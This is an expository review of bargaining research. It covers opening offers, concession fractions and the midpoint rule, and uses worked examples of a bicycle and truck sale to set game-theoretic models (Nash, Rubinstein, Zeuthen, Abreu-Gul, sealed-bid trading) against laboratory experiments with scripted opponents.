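# Opening offers, concessions and the midpoint in experimental bargaining

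## Opening positions, concessions and the midpoint

In bargaining, two parties who could both gain from a deal, but who want different terms, try to agree on one. The terms may be a price, a wage, a division of shares or a sum paid to end a lawsuit. Each party usually begins by naming terms better for itself than it expects to get, and the two then move towards each other until they agree or give up. Economists, psychologists and legal scholars have long tried to work out what determines the outcome. The opening positions may matter, and so may the way each side makes concessions afterwards. Agreed prices also tend to fall about halfway between the two openings, which looks like a clue, though people who cite this pattern often mean different things by "halfway".

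### A sale in numbers

Suppose someone wants to sell a used bicycle, and a dealer will pay 75 for it. Selling to the dealer is the seller's *outside option*, what the seller gets without an agreement. The seller's *reservation value*, the worst terms a party would accept before preferring no deal, is therefore 75. The buyer can get an equivalent bicycle in a shop for 95, so the buyer's reservation value is 95. Both parties prefer any price between 75 and 95 to no deal, and this range is the *bargaining zone*. Its width, 20, is the surplus they have to divide. At a price of 80, the seller gains 5 over the dealer's price and the buyer saves 15 on the shop's.

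Normally, neither the seller nor the buyer knows the other's limit. The seller opens by asking for 100 (an *opening demand*), and the buyer replies with a *counteroffer* of 60. They then make *concessions*, which are moves from their own last position towards the other's. The seller might come down to 90 and the buyer go up to 70, and then they might move to 85 and 75. They either settle or reach an *impasse*, in which case the seller goes to the dealer and the buyer to the shop.

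Real reservation values are less firm than these. Dierickx (1995), in *Price Negotiations*, a teaching note on haggling, warns that a car's average list price is not an outside option, because nobody has offered to pay it. In a lawsuit, the outside option is a forecast of what a court would award, minus the cost of litigating, and both lawyers and clients tend to forecast in their own favour. Opening offers may even change reservation values. Lipp, Smolinski and Kesting (2023), in *Beyond the First Offer*, cite an experiment by Kristensen and Gärling in which the seller's first offer influenced the buyer's reservation price.

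### The concession fraction

Write S for the seller's opening, B for the buyer's opening and P for the agreed price. The seller's *concession fraction*, k, is the part of the gap between the openings that the seller has given up by the time of settlement:

k = (S − P) / (S − B), and so P = S − k(S − B).

The buyer has conceded the remaining share of the gap, 1 − k. With S = 100, B = 60 and k = 1/2, the price is 100 − 20 = 80, which is the *opening midpoint*, the average of the two opening offers. The parties therefore settle at the opening midpoint exactly when their total concessions are equal.

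The formula holds for every settlement between the openings, whatever brought it about, so it cannot by itself show whether openings or concessions matter more. That depends on how k changes when an opening changes. Suppose the seller asks for 120 instead of 100 and the buyer still opens at 60. If k stays at 1/2, the price rises to 90 and the seller's gain over the dealer's price goes from 5 to 15. If k rises to 2/3, the price is 80 again, because the seller concedes the extra 20. At k = 0.6 the price is 84. In general, raising the opening from S to S′ raises the price only if the new concession fraction is below (S′ − P) / (S′ − B), where P is the price that the lower opening would have brought. Formal models of bargaining differ on whether openings should affect the price at all.

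An extreme counteroffer can also cancel the effect of a tough opening on the midpoint before anyone has conceded. If the buyer answers the demand for 120 with 40 instead of 60, the opening midpoint is back at 80. This is plausible because, in the earlier research that Lipp and colleagues review, first offers and counteroffers are correlated, and extreme first offers have drawn more extreme counteroffers.

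Asking for too little reduces the value a party can capture, while asking for too much reduces the chance of a deal, according to advice from Deepak Malhotra and Max Bazerman reprinted in *Making Offers and Other Concessions*, a law-school reader by Folberg, Golann and colleagues (2010). In the bicycle sale, suppose that the demand for 100 would certainly have led to a deal at 80, a gain of 5. A demand for 120 that leads to 90 when it succeeds gains 15, so it is worth more on average if it fails less than two times in three. If the seller ends up conceding 0.6 of the gap, the gain is 9, and the higher demand is worth more only if it fails less than four times in nine. The seller therefore needs to know how k responds to the higher demand and how often talks collapse, but a study that reports only agreed prices leaves out the second.

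The size of that risk is disputed. Lipp and colleagues cite two studies in which extreme first offers made impasse more likely, perhaps because the other side concluded that no bargaining zone existed. Dierickx sees no clear evidence that tough openings cause more deadlocks than moderate ones, and describes a classroom pair who opened at 3,500 and 5,000, both inside their bargaining zone, and still failed to agree. He makes an exception for "outrageous" openings, which he thinks destroy the negotiator's credibility. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about which offers count as extreme.

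### Three claims about the middle

People use "splitting the difference" to mean three different things. The first is that the final price falls at the opening midpoint. The second is that a party choosing its next offer tends to pick the *latest-offer midpoint*, the average of the two most recent offers. The third is the *equal split*, in which each party gets half of the total to be divided, whatever the two proposed beforehand. In a sale that total is the surplus, so an equal split of the bicycle's surplus means a price of 85, halfway between the reservation values of 75 and 95, while the opening midpoint is 80.

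Dierickx recorded a training exercise in which two executives bargained over an old truck fitted for snow-ploughing. Opening positions, concessions and the midpoint can be distinguished in their exchange. The seller could get 3,500 for the truck as spare parts, and the buyer had found an equivalent one at 5,500. Their offers were as follows.

| Stage | Seller asks | Buyer offers | Midpoint of the two |
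|---|---|---|---|
| Openings | about 9,000 | 4,000 | 6,500 |
| Second offers | 8,000 | 4,500 | 6,250 |
| Third offers | 7,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| Last offers | 6,200 | 5,250 | 5,725 |

At that point one of them proposed meeting halfway, and they closed at 5,725. The opening midpoint was 6,500 and an equal split of the surplus would have been 4,500, so only the latest-offer midpoint matches the deal. The seller conceded 3,275 of the opening gap of 5,000, a concession fraction of about 0.66, but still gained 2,225, more than the entire surplus of 2,000. Conceding most of the gap doesn't indicate a bad bargain if one's own opening offer created most of it. The buyer paid 225 more than the equivalent truck would have cost, and justified the price by pointing to a budget of 6,000.

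The claims can also coincide, which is one reason for the confusion. When both sides concede in equal steps, as in the bicycle sale's 100 and 60, 90 and 70, 85 and 75, the latest-offer midpoint stays at the opening midpoint. The opening midpoint also gives an equal split only if the seller's demand exceeds the buyer's limit by as much as the buyer's offer falls short of the seller's limit. In the bicycle sale those distances are 5 and 15, so the midpoint favours the buyer, who opened further beyond the other side's limit.

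The claim about latest offers comes from *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining* (Keniston, Larsen and colleagues, 2021), which examined sequences of offers in seven kinds of real bargaining, from used cars to trade tariffs. In its example, a seller asks 200, hears 160 and then proposes 180. The paper distinguishes this from an equal split of the surplus, which the parties could not aim at without knowing each other's limits. It also notes that earlier experimenters used "split the difference" to mean dividing a known surplus after each player has received the value of an outside option. The claim is about what people propose, and the other side may reject the 180. Late in the talks, the midpoint of the latest offers can also be far from the midpoint of the opening offers.

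### Raiffa's midpoint rule

The claim about openings and final prices goes back to *The Art and Science of Negotiation* (1982) by Howard Raiffa, a mathematician and game theorist. Raiffa called the exchange of offers the negotiation dance. According to Lipp and colleagues, he held that the midpoint between the first offers is the best predictor of the final contract, provided that the midpoint lies within the bargaining zone. Practitioners add that the opening offers must be reasonable. For instance, ADR Times' *The Predictability of Distributive Bargaining* places the likely settlement at the midpoint of the first two reasonable offers.

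The condition about the zone matters because a tough opening can push the midpoint outside it. If the bicycle buyer opens at 60, the midpoint passes the buyer's limit of 95 once the seller asks for more than 130. If the seller asks for 140, the midpoint is 100, and any deal requires the seller to concede at least 45 of the 80 between the two openings. As openings get tougher, equal concessions eventually stop producing a deal, so either k rises or the talks fail. In the truck sale, for example, the opening midpoint of 6,500 was well above the buyer's limit, and the seller conceded much more than half of the gap.

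"Reasonable" is harder to define, and openings can meet the condition about the zone without being reasonable. If a bicycle seller asks for 165 and the buyer offers 5, the midpoint is 85, at the centre of the bargaining zone, but hardly anyone would call those openings reasonable. If an observer calls openings reasonable only after seeing that the price was near the middle, the rule can never fail. Dierickx offers a test that does not depend on the final price. He argues that an opening is credible if the other party can believe that the person making it thought it might be acceptable. A demand for 7,000 is not credible when everyone knows that the buyer will pay at most 5,500, but it may be a good opening when nobody knows what the item is worth, even though the buyer will refuse it.

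Some writers recommend aiming for the midpoint as well as predicting that bargainers will settle there. The researcher O. Bartos recommended that negotiators aim to be fair to both sides. Gerald Williams and Charles Craver, in an account reprinted by Folberg and colleagues, describe such negotiators as opening reasonably, working towards the midpoint between the two openings, and withholding further concessions if the other side does not return them. If enough people bargain this way, prices will cluster at the midpoint because people think it fair, but this is only one of several competing explanations for the clustering.

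The midpoint also does not reflect the gap between the opening offers. Lipp and colleagues point out that openings of 13 and 17 have the same midpoint, 15, as openings of 5 and 25, although the gap is 4 in the first pair and 20 in the second. Raiffa's rule predicts the same price for both pairs, but there is no reason to expect talks to fail equally often.

The midpoint also depends on the scale used to measure it. Schwab and Heise studied job-discrimination suits that settled in a federal court in Illinois between 1999 and 2004. Settlements were typically far closer in dollars to the defendant's offer than to the plaintiff's demand, but the typical settlement was halfway between them on a logarithmic scale. The logarithmic midpoint is the square root of the product of the two numbers. For a demand of $400,000 and an offer of $25,000, it is $100,000, whereas the ordinary midpoint is $212,500.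 A plaintiff who settles at $100,000 has given up 80 per cent of the gap in dollars. So when one opening is many times the other, a finding that the parties "split the difference" may be compatible with very unequal concessions.

### Three senses of "drive"

The claim that openings drive the split may mean only that they *predict* it, so that someone who knows the openings can guess the price better than someone who does not. There is plenty of evidence for this, though it does not always favour tough openings. In *Tactical Behavior and Negotiation Outcomes*, a study of bargaining with room for joint gains, sellers' results improved steadily with their opening offers, but buyers' results followed an inverted U and were best for openings in the middle of the range. However, openings can predict the price without affecting it. A bicycle seller who has a dealer's offer of 90 may well open at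 130 and also refuse anything below 90. The high opening then goes with a high price even if the buyer ignores it.

Openings *cause* the split if changing only the opening changes the price. Experimenters can test this by assigning first offers at random, or by pairing people with a *scripted opponent*, whose offers the experimenter has fixed in advance. *Free bargaining*, in which either party may make or accept offers at any moment until time runs out, is more realistic, but the bargainers choose their own openings, so other factors that vary with those choices may also affect the price.

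An opening offer could have such an effect through *anchoring*, the pull of a number already heard on a later judgement or offer. Orr and Guthrie, in *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation*, describe a classic demonstration by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who rigged a wheel of fortune to stop at 10 or 65 and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number. People who saw 10 then estimated 25 per cent, and those who saw 65 estimated 45 per cent. In a study of house prices by Greg Northcraft and Margaret Neale, which Folberg and colleagues include in their reader, estate agents toured a house and received an information sheet with a list price drawn at random from four, between $119,000 and $149,000. Agents given a higher list price valued the house more highly, though over 80 per cent of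 the agents denied that the list price had influenced them. The study is good evidence that anchoring affects judgement, but nobody in it bargained, so it doesn't show how much of the effect would survive a round of concessions.

In an experiment closer to bargaining, Lipp and colleagues had 190 people make a first offer for a car, as buyer or seller. A program then made each a counteroffer that was 5, 20 or 50 per cent away from their opening, chosen at random. Going by the group averages, buyers raised their next offer by about 180 after the mildest counteroffer and by about 720 after the harshest, but those moves were about 55 and 23 per cent of the gap between their opening and the counteroffer. Sellers showed the same pattern. Whether people "conceded more" to a harsh counteroffer therefore depends on whether the concession is measured in money or as a share of the gap. The exchange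 stopped after that second offer, so the experiment does not show what k would have been at settlement.

The remaining sense concerns *differences between groups*. Suppose that one group of sellers gets 85 on average and another gets 80, against buyers who all open at 60. The better-paid group may have opened at 110 and the other at 100, with both conceding half of the gap. Or both groups may have opened at 100, with the better-paid one conceding three eighths of the gap and the other one half. The difference is 5 in both cases, but openings explain it only in the first. Openings can therefore have a strong effect on prices in general and still explain none of the difference between two groups that open alike. Lipp and colleagues describe an experiment by Kray and others in which women made lower first offers than men when the experimenters had presented the task as a test of negotiating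 ability, but not otherwise. To explain lower pay by lower openings, a researcher would also have to show that the openings changed the final price and that the two groups conceded similar shares of the gap.

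## What bargaining models predict about openings and concessions

Raiffa's rule describes where agreed prices tend to end up, but it doesn't explain why either party would stop there. Economists' models start from the parties' incentives, and in most of them the midpoint between the opening offers has no special significance.

Rasmusen's lecture notes, *Bargaining* (1999), start with a game that consists only of opening demands. Smith and Jones each name a share of a pie at the same time. If the shares add up to no more than the whole pie, each player gets what he named, and otherwise both get nothing. The game has many *equilibria*, or pairs of demands where neither player could do better by changing only his own. If Jones asks for 30 per cent, for example, Smith does best by asking for 70, and if Smith asks for 70, Jones does best by asking for 30. Splits of 50 and 50 or 90 and 10 are also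 equilibria. To predict a single split, a theorist has to add something to the game, such as outside options, a loss from waiting or doubt about how stubborn the other player is.

### Outside options and attitudes to risk

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash modelled bargaining without offers. He listed four properties that a reasonable agreement should have and proved that only one agreement has them all. No other possible agreement should be better for both parties. The agreement should treat parties in identical positions identically. It should stay the same if options that the parties would not have chosen are removed. It should not depend on the units used to measure *utility*, a number for how much a party values an outcome, given the party's attitude to risk. Nash's solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains in utility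 over their outside options.

In the bicycle sale, the seller can get 75 from a dealer and the buyer can pay 95 in a shop. If utility is simply money, the product is (P − 75)(95 − P), which is 75 at a price of 80 and reaches its maximum of 100 at a price of 85. If the dealer's offer rises to 81, the solution moves to 88. A cautious buyer also pays more. If the dealer's offer is still 75 but the buyer's utility is the square root of the money saved, so that saving 16 is only twice as good as saving 4, the solution is about 88.3 and the seller gets two thirds of the surplus.

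This calculation does not use the opening offers. If the seller asks for 100 and the buyer offers 60, the seller concedes 0.375 of the gap at a price of 85. If the seller asks for 120 instead, the price is still 85 and the concession fraction rises to 0.58. The parties therefore concede whatever is needed to get from their openings to the predicted price. This prediction holds only if both parties know each other's position, as Nash assumed. A party who does not know the other side's limit may reasonably learn something from its opening offer.

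### The cost of waiting

In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two players take turns proposing a division. After each proposal, the other player either accepts it or waits one round and makes a counteroffer. Each round of delay multiplies the value of a share by the *discount factor* d, a number between 0 and 1. If d is 0.9, a gain of 10 in the next round is worth 9 now.

Call x the share that a proposer can secure. A responder who refuses becomes the proposer in the next round and can secure x then, which is worth dx now. The proposer therefore has to leave the responder dx and can keep the rest:

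x = 1 − dx, and so x = 1/(1 + d).

This is the only equilibrium that does not depend on empty threats. With d = 0.9, the proposer gets 0.526 of the surplus. In the bicycle sale, the seller would open at 85.53 if moving first, the buyer would open at 84.47 if moving first, and the other would accept immediately. As d approaches 1, the advantage of going first disappears and the division approaches Nash's.

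Since the first offer is accepted, there are no counteroffers or concessions to observe. Even a single exchange of rejected offers contradicts the basic model, whatever the final price. In the model, a seller who asks for too much gains less. If the seller opens at 90 instead of 85.53, the buyer refuses and proposes 84.47 in the next round. The seller accepts and gains 9.47, worth 8.53 when discounted to the first round, compared with 10.53 from the right opening. The buyer would have made the same counteroffer after a demand for 900. A tough opening therefore delays agreement and loses the first proposer's advantage, without influencing later offers.

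In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) object that slight impatience between offers determines the whole outcome here. When offers follow each other quickly, the split depends on how long each player needs to make a counteroffer. Suppose the players are equally impatient, but the seller needs five seconds after rejecting an offer and the buyer needs ten. The seller then gets 10/(10 + 5), or two thirds of the surplus, however short both delays are compared with the life of the deal. Abreu and Gul admit that a critic could make a similar complaint about the slight irrationality in their own theory.

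### The risk of breakdown

In 1930 the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen described a process of gradual concessions, and John Harsanyi showed in 1956 that it leads to Nash's solution. When the two parties' demands are incompatible, each can accept the other's demand or insist on its own and risk a breakdown. A party's *risk limit* is the highest probability of breakdown at which insisting is still worthwhile. Zeuthen assumed that the party with the lower risk limit makes the next concession.

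Suppose that A and B have 100 to divide and each gets nothing if they fail to agree. A demands 80 and B demands 60. Accepting B's demand would give A 40, so A should insist as long as 80(1 − p) is at least 40, where p is the probability of breakdown. The highest such p is A's risk limit, (80 − 40)/80 = 0.50. B would get only 20 by accepting A's demand, so B's limit is (60 − 20)/60 = 0.67. A has more to lose from a breakdown, so A's limit is lower and A concedes first. If the parties move in steps of 10, and both move when their limits are equal, the bargaining goes as follows.

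| A demands | B demands | A's risk limit | B's risk limit | Who concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 60 | 0.50 | 0.67 | A |
| 70 | 60 | 0.43 | 0.50 | A |
| 60 | 60 | 0.33 | 0.33 | both |
| 50 | 50 | | | agreement |

Harsanyi made the link to Nash by multiplying the two shares in each proposal. A's opening would give A 80 and B 20, a product of 1,600, and B's would give A 40 and B 60, a product of 2,400. A little algebra shows that the party whose proposal has the smaller product always has the lower risk limit. Each concession replaces a smaller product with a larger one, until the parties reach the largest possible product, 2,500, at a 50-50 split.

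Suppose A and B are dividing 100, and A opens by demanding 80 while B offers A 40. Zeuthen's process ends with A getting 50, so A gives up 30 and B gives up 10. A's concession fraction is 0.75, because A makes 30 of the 40 conceded in total. The midpoint rule would give A 60, the average of 80 and 40, so these openings can distinguish the two predictions. If A demands 90 and B still offers 40, the midpoint rises to 65, but Zeuthen's process still ends at 50. If A and B each demand 70, the openings can't distinguish the predictions, because both are 50.

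Unequal openings do not always separate Zeuthen's prediction from the opening midpoint. If A could get 20 without an agreement, A's risk limit at the start would be (80 − 40)/(80 − 20) = 0.67, the same as B's. The two would then make equal concessions and finish at 60-40, which is the midpoint. So an experimenter has to choose the outside options along with the openings. Even in the original example, a result of 50-50 would not prove that anyone had compared risks, since people who like equal shares would also end there. The order of the concessions is better evidence, because A must concede first in Zeuthen's process.

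The model's weak point is its assumption that the bargainer with the lower risk limit will concede. A may know that its limit is lower and still refuse, hoping B will believe that A never concedes.

### Posing as someone who will not move

In Abreu and Gul's model, each party has a small chance of being *obstinate*, which means that it always demands a fixed share and refuses anything less. Otherwise it is rational, but it can imitate an obstinate party. One party states a demand, and the other either accepts it or makes an incompatible demand, in which case each waits for the other to give in.

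In this model, a partial concession soon leads to a full one if offers can follow each other quickly. A party that concedes anything reveals that it is not obstinate. Its opponent may still be obstinate, and can keep pretending to be, so the party that conceded soon has to accept the opponent's whole demand. The settlement is therefore one of the two openings, and a party's concession fraction is either 0 or 1. If A demands 80 and B demands 60, A gets either 80 or 40, never the opening midpoint of 60 or the 50 predicted by Zeuthen's process. The average over many pairs could still be close to 60 if A and B get their demands about equally often, so a researcher would need to look at individual settlements to test this prediction.

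How quickly each party gives in depends on what keeps the *other* party waiting. Write a1 and a2 for the two demands as fractions of the total, and r_j for the rate at which party j discounts the future. If j gives in now, j gets 1 − a_i, which is what party i's demand leaves. Waiting a short time t costs j about r_j(1 − a_i)t. But there is a chance that i gives in during that time, and j would then get a_j instead of 1 − a_i, an improvement of a1 + a2 − 1. If i gives in at a rate q_i, the expected benefit of waiting is q_i(a1 + a2 − 1)t. For j to be indifferent between waiting and giving in, cost and benefit must be equal, so

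q_i = r_j(1 − a_i)/(a1 + a2 − 1).

Suppose that both parties discount at 10 per cent a week. A, who demands 0.8, gives in at a rate of 0.1 × 0.2/0.4, or 5 per cent a week. B, who demands 0.6, gives in at 10 per cent a week. A's slower rate hurts A's reputation for obstinacy. Because a rational A rarely gives in, another week of holding out is weak evidence that A is obstinate. The same week is stronger evidence that B is obstinate, because a rational B would have been more likely to give in by then.

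The two reputations for obstinacy have to reach certainty at the same moment, because if B knew for sure at some date that A was obstinate, a rational B would give in then, and A would never give in just before that date. Suppose that each party starts with a 5 per cent chance of being obstinate, and that B would need about 30 weeks to convince A completely, while A would need about 60 to convince B. A can catch up only by giving in at the very start with a probability of about 0.78, so that an A who is still holding out afterwards is much more likely to be obstinate.

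A rational A can therefore expect only 40 out of 100, while a rational B can expect about 51. If A had demanded 50, and B still thought there was a 5 per cent chance that A was obstinate, B would have been the greedier party and would have given in immediately with a probability of about 0.45. A could then have expected between 44 and 45. In this model, as in Rubinstein's, a party can do worse by asking for more, but here the opening influences what happens next.

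The main harm from tough openings is delay. If both parties in this example demand 70, neither gives in at the start. A rational party can then expect only 30, and delay consumes more than 40 of the 100. Permanent impasse requires both parties to be obstinate, which happens once in 400 cases, so a study that counted only failed negotiations would miss nearly all of that loss. The delay disappears as obstinate people become very rare. If there are also enough different demands to imitate, the shares become inversely proportional to the parties' discount rates, so equally patient parties get half each.

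Abreu and Gul also show that, once the parties have stated their demands, the outcome hardly depends on who can make an offer when, so the five-second and ten-second pauses no longer have much effect. Who states a demand first can still matter. The result also depends on obstinate parties being completely inflexible. If some of them demanded a share but would secretly take four fifths of it, the details of the procedure could matter again.

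Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested the model in the laboratory by introducing obstinate types into the bargaining. Some subjects imitated these types, as the theory predicts, while others opened with demands low enough to be compatible with the obstinate ones. But subjects made aggressive demands more often, and their conflicts lasted longer, than the model predicts. The results support the idea that people open high to look immovable. They give much weaker support to the exact rates and suggest that the model underestimates the delay that tough openings cause.

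### Sealed offers and private values

In all of these models, both parties know how much there is to divide, but the bicycle buyer and seller do not. Either may turn down a good deal because they misjudge the other's limit. Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, analysed this problem using a simple rule in which the buyer and seller each submit one sealed offer at the same time. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade, and the price is the midpoint of the two offers. Otherwise there is no deal.

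When an experiment's rules set the price at the midpoint between the two opening offers, we can't learn from midpoint prices how people concede. Why bargainers might choose a midpoint when nobody imposes it is a separate question. The rule does isolate the choice of an opening offer, since nobody can correct a bad one later.

Suppose that the buyer's value v and the seller's cost c (their reservation values) are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and that each party knows only its own. A buyer who raises the bid slightly gains trades with sellers whose asks were just above the old bid, and earns v minus the bid on each. But the price of every trade that would have happened anyway also rises, by half of the increase in the bid. *Static Applications with Incomplete Information*, a textbook chapter from MIT OpenCourseWare, derives the best bid by first assuming that asks rise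 in a straight line with cost. If the lowest ask is s, the two effects balance at a bid of 2v/3 + s/3. By the same reasoning, if the highest bid is t, the seller's best ask is 2c/3 + t/3.

The lowest ask comes from a seller with a cost of 0, so s = t/3. The highest bid comes from a buyer with a value of 1, so t = 2/3 + s/3. These two equations give s = 1/4 and t = 3/4, and the offers are

bid = 2v/3 + 1/12 and ask = 2c/3 + 1/4.

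The bid reaches the ask only if 2(v − c)/3 is at least 1/6, so v − c must be at least 1/4. For example, a buyer with a value of 0.60 bids 0.483 and a seller with a cost of 0.40 asks 0.517. They fail to trade, although any price between 0.40 and 0.60 would have benefited both. If both had named their true limits, they would have traded at 0.50 and gained 0.10 each. But honesty is not an equilibrium, because a buyer who expected an honest seller would bid less than the full value.

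With values spread evenly like this, about 44 per cent of the pairs who could gain from trade fail to trade. These pairs have the least to gain, so buyers and sellers still capture about 84 per cent of the total possible gains. Counting failed deals therefore overstates the loss from shading offers.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no equilibrium of any bargaining game gives higher expected gains in this case, as long as either party can refuse to take part. More generally, if the ranges of possible values and costs overlap and have no gaps, no rule can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. In the example, that subsidy would have to be at least 1/6 per encounter, as much as the average surplus. Some impasses are therefore unavoidable even between skilled bargainers, so a failed negotiation is not by itself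 evidence that someone opened too aggressively.

The formula for the best bid also implies that a buyer should bid more when sellers are tougher. If the buyer expected all sellers to ask 0.09 more, the best bid would rise by 0.03, because the buyer has only one chance to bid and a slightly higher bid makes a trade more likely. An extreme counteroffer makes more sense in open bargaining, where the second party can still concede later.

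Openings in this model depend on a party's beliefs about the other side as well as on its own limit. Parco and Murphy (2012), in *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining*, describe a case where sellers' costs run from 0 to 100 and buyers' values run from 0 to 200. A seller with a cost of 40 should then ask about 77, compared with about 52 if values ran only to 100. Sellers who expect buyers with higher values will thus open higher and get better prices, even if their costs are the same as other sellers'.

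The straight-line equilibrium is only one of many. In another, both parties treat some price, say 0.50, as the only possible one. Buyers with values of at least 0.50 bid it, sellers with costs of at most 0.50 ask it, and everyone else makes an offer that cannot succeed. The pair with a value of 0.60 and a cost of 0.40 would trade. However, a buyer with a value of 0.45 could no longer trade even with a seller whose cost was 0, and the traders would capture only 75 per cent of the possible gains. The theory does not determine which equilibrium people will play, so experiments are needed to find out.

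### What people do with sealed offers

In *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, Radner and Schotter (1989) ran eight experiments with this rule. Their subjects captured a large part of the gains from trade, and their offers broadly followed the straight-line equilibrium. In *(In)efficiency in Private Value Bargaining with Naive Players*, Possajennikov and Saran (2023) cite three later studies that found the same pattern, all for values and costs spread evenly over the same range.

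That agreement does not show that the subjects reasoned their way to an equilibrium. Possajennikov and Saran (2018), in *Inefficiency in Private Value Bargaining with Naive Players*, an earlier version of their work, point out that much shallower reasoning can produce the same average offers. If a quarter of people chose the best reply to an opponent who makes random offers, and the rest chose the best reply to the first group, their combined offers would match the straight-line equilibrium on average, although neither group is playing it.

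Their own experiment separated the two explanations by using only two possible costs, 10 and 70, and two possible values, 30 and 90. The gaps between these numbers allow every worthwhile trade to happen in equilibrium. The low-cost seller and the low-value buyer both name 30, and the high-cost seller and the high-value buyer both name 70. The only pair that doesn't trade is the high-cost seller and the low-value buyer, who have nothing to gain from trading. But this equilibrium requires some traders to accept zero profit. For example, when the low-value buyer trades with the low-cost seller, the price is 30, which is all the item is worth to that buyer.

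The subjects did not find this solution. Most of them shaded their offers, often repeated what had worked before, and missed some worthwhile trades. In some sessions, subjects could unknowingly face a computer that always named its true value or cost. In theory, the chance of facing one should lead people to shade more, which would destroy the efficient equilibrium. But Possajennikov and Saran found no clear change in shading and no fall in efficiency. A model in which people start with shallow reasoning and then learn from results fitted the offers better than the equilibrium models.

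Conversation helped more, and efficiency rose in the 2018 version when some pairs talked face to face before making their offers. Some revealed their values to each other, and others agreed on a single price. Efficiency still fell short of the maximum because a number of traders lied about their value or cost and sometimes lost the deal as a result. Possajennikov and Saran report that in earlier experiments with evenly spread values, pairs who could talk exceeded the gains that Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem allows in equilibrium.

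Parco and Murphy tested whether people would stop shading their offers if shading could no longer raise their earnings. They had 40 students play 50 rounds each, with a new random partner every round, and gave both parties to a deal a bonus of half the difference between the bid and the ask. With this bonus added to the ordinary profit, a buyer earns the buyer's value minus the seller's ask, and a seller earns the buyer's bid minus the seller's cost. A party's own offer then affects only whether there is a deal. A buyer with a value of 120 who faces an ask of 100 earns 20 with any bid of 100 or more, and nothing with a bid of 95.

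In an earlier experiment with the same bonus, Parco and Rapoport found that people still shaded their offers, and suspected that the instructions had confused them. Parco and Murphy therefore rewrote the instructions to spell out that a player's own offer affected that player's earnings only by determining whether there was a deal. Many students still shaded their offers, even though a tough opening could not improve the price and could only lose the deal.

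## Experiments with a scripted opponent

Parco and Murphy's students each made a single offer per round, so they had no chance to concede. Since the 1960s, social psychologists have studied concessions by having people bargain for several rounds against a scripted opponent. The subject usually believes the opponent is another participant in a different room.

Many of these experiments use a game that Siegel and Fouraker described in 1960. They called it a *bilateral monopoly*, because the item has only one possible seller and one possible buyer. Woznick (1978) explains the usual form in *The Effect of Power Distribution and Motivation Orientation on Negotiated Outcomes*. Each party knows what it would earn at every possible price, and the two exchange offers until they settle or the session ends.

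Suppose that an experimenter scripts the seller in the bicycle sale. The seller opens at 100 or 120 and comes down by either 1 or 3 in each round. After ten concessions, the four possible scripts have reached these demands:

| Opening demand | Concessions of 1 | Concessions of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 70 |
| 120 | 110 | 90 |

In free bargaining, the sellers who open at 120 may also be the ones who concede slowly, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate. An experimenter who assigns buyers to the four scripts at random can test separately whether the higher opening and the smaller concessions raise the price. The two may also interact, for example if a high opening raises the price only when the concessions that follow are small.

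However, the experimenter cannot vary the opening, the concessions and the final demand independently. After n concessions of size c, a seller who opened at S demands S − nc, so raising the opening by 20 without changing the concessions also raises the final demand by 20. If buyers then pay more, they may be reacting to the opening itself, or they may just be accepting the lowest price the seller will offer. The two scripts that end at 90 have the same final demand, but they differ in both the opening and the concessions.

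### Toughness and reciprocity

Siegel and Fouraker thought that bargainers do better by being tough. In their *level-of-aspiration theory*, a bargainer who meets a tough opponent lowers his or her target and therefore concedes more. In a rival theory, associated with Osgood's work of 1962, people respond to concessions with concessions of their own, so a bargainer can obtain concessions by making them. *A multilevel approach to the process of concession-making in price negotiations* (Nagler, Wilken and colleagues, 2018) traces most research on concession strategies to these two ideas.

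The theories make opposite predictions about the size of concessions. If the bicycle seller comes down by 3 in each round instead of 1, level-of-aspiration theory predicts that the buyer will become more hopeful and concede less, while reciprocity theory predicts that the buyer will concede more. The theories conflict less clearly over opening offers. A high opening demand may lower the buyer's hopes, but it also gives the seller room to make concessions that the buyer may feel obliged to return. Evidence that high openings help the seller therefore doesn't count against reciprocity.

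In *Level-of-Aspiration Theory and Initial Stance in Bargaining*, MacMurray and Lawler (1986) reviewed the earlier experiments and found the most consistent support for level-of-aspiration theory in studies of opening offers. Opponents who stayed tough throughout often got few concessions, and sometimes no agreement. MacMurray and Lawler suggest that people's targets are flexible at first and harden as the talks go on, so an opponent's toughness would lower those targets mainly at the beginning.

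### Varying the opening and the concessions

In *Opening Offer and Frequency of Concession as Bargaining Strategies* (1967), Chertkoff and Conley varied the two factors in their title, with 240 subjects. Liebert and colleagues (1968) studied the effects of the opening offer and information about the other side, with 40 subjects. Yukl (1974) had 60 college students bargain over a car, and varied the opponent's opening offer and the size and frequency of the opponent's concessions.

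In all three experiments, tougher openings went with better final terms for the party that made them. The correlation between the opening and the final price was 0.42 for Chertkoff and Conley, 0.48 for Liebert and colleagues and 0.52 for Yukl. Squaring these figures shows that openings accounted for about 18 to 27 per cent of the variation in final prices. But an experimenter can raise that share by placing the scripted openings further apart, so we can't conclude from these percentages whether openings or concessions matter more in general.

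It is less clear how the openings had their effect. According to Nagler and colleagues, both Liebert and Yukl found that extreme openings drew milder counteroffers but had no significant effect on the subject's total concessions. MacMurray and Lawler cite the same two experiments as evidence that tough openings extract larger concessions. Both groups could be right if they count concessions from different starting points. Suppose a bicycle buyer would normally open at 60 and settle at 80, but opens at 64 and settles at 84 when the seller demands more. The buyer concedes 20 in both cases if we count from the buyer's actual opening, but 24 in the second case if we count from 60. The tough opening would then have raised the buyer's counteroffer but not the amount the buyer conceded afterwards.

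Reviewers also disagree about Komorita and Brenner's 1968 experiment. Nagler and colleagues list it among the studies behind the advice to open high and concede little, whereas MacMurray and Lawler list it among those in which constant toughness produced few concessions. An experiment can fit both descriptions if a tough opening helps and continued toughness does not.

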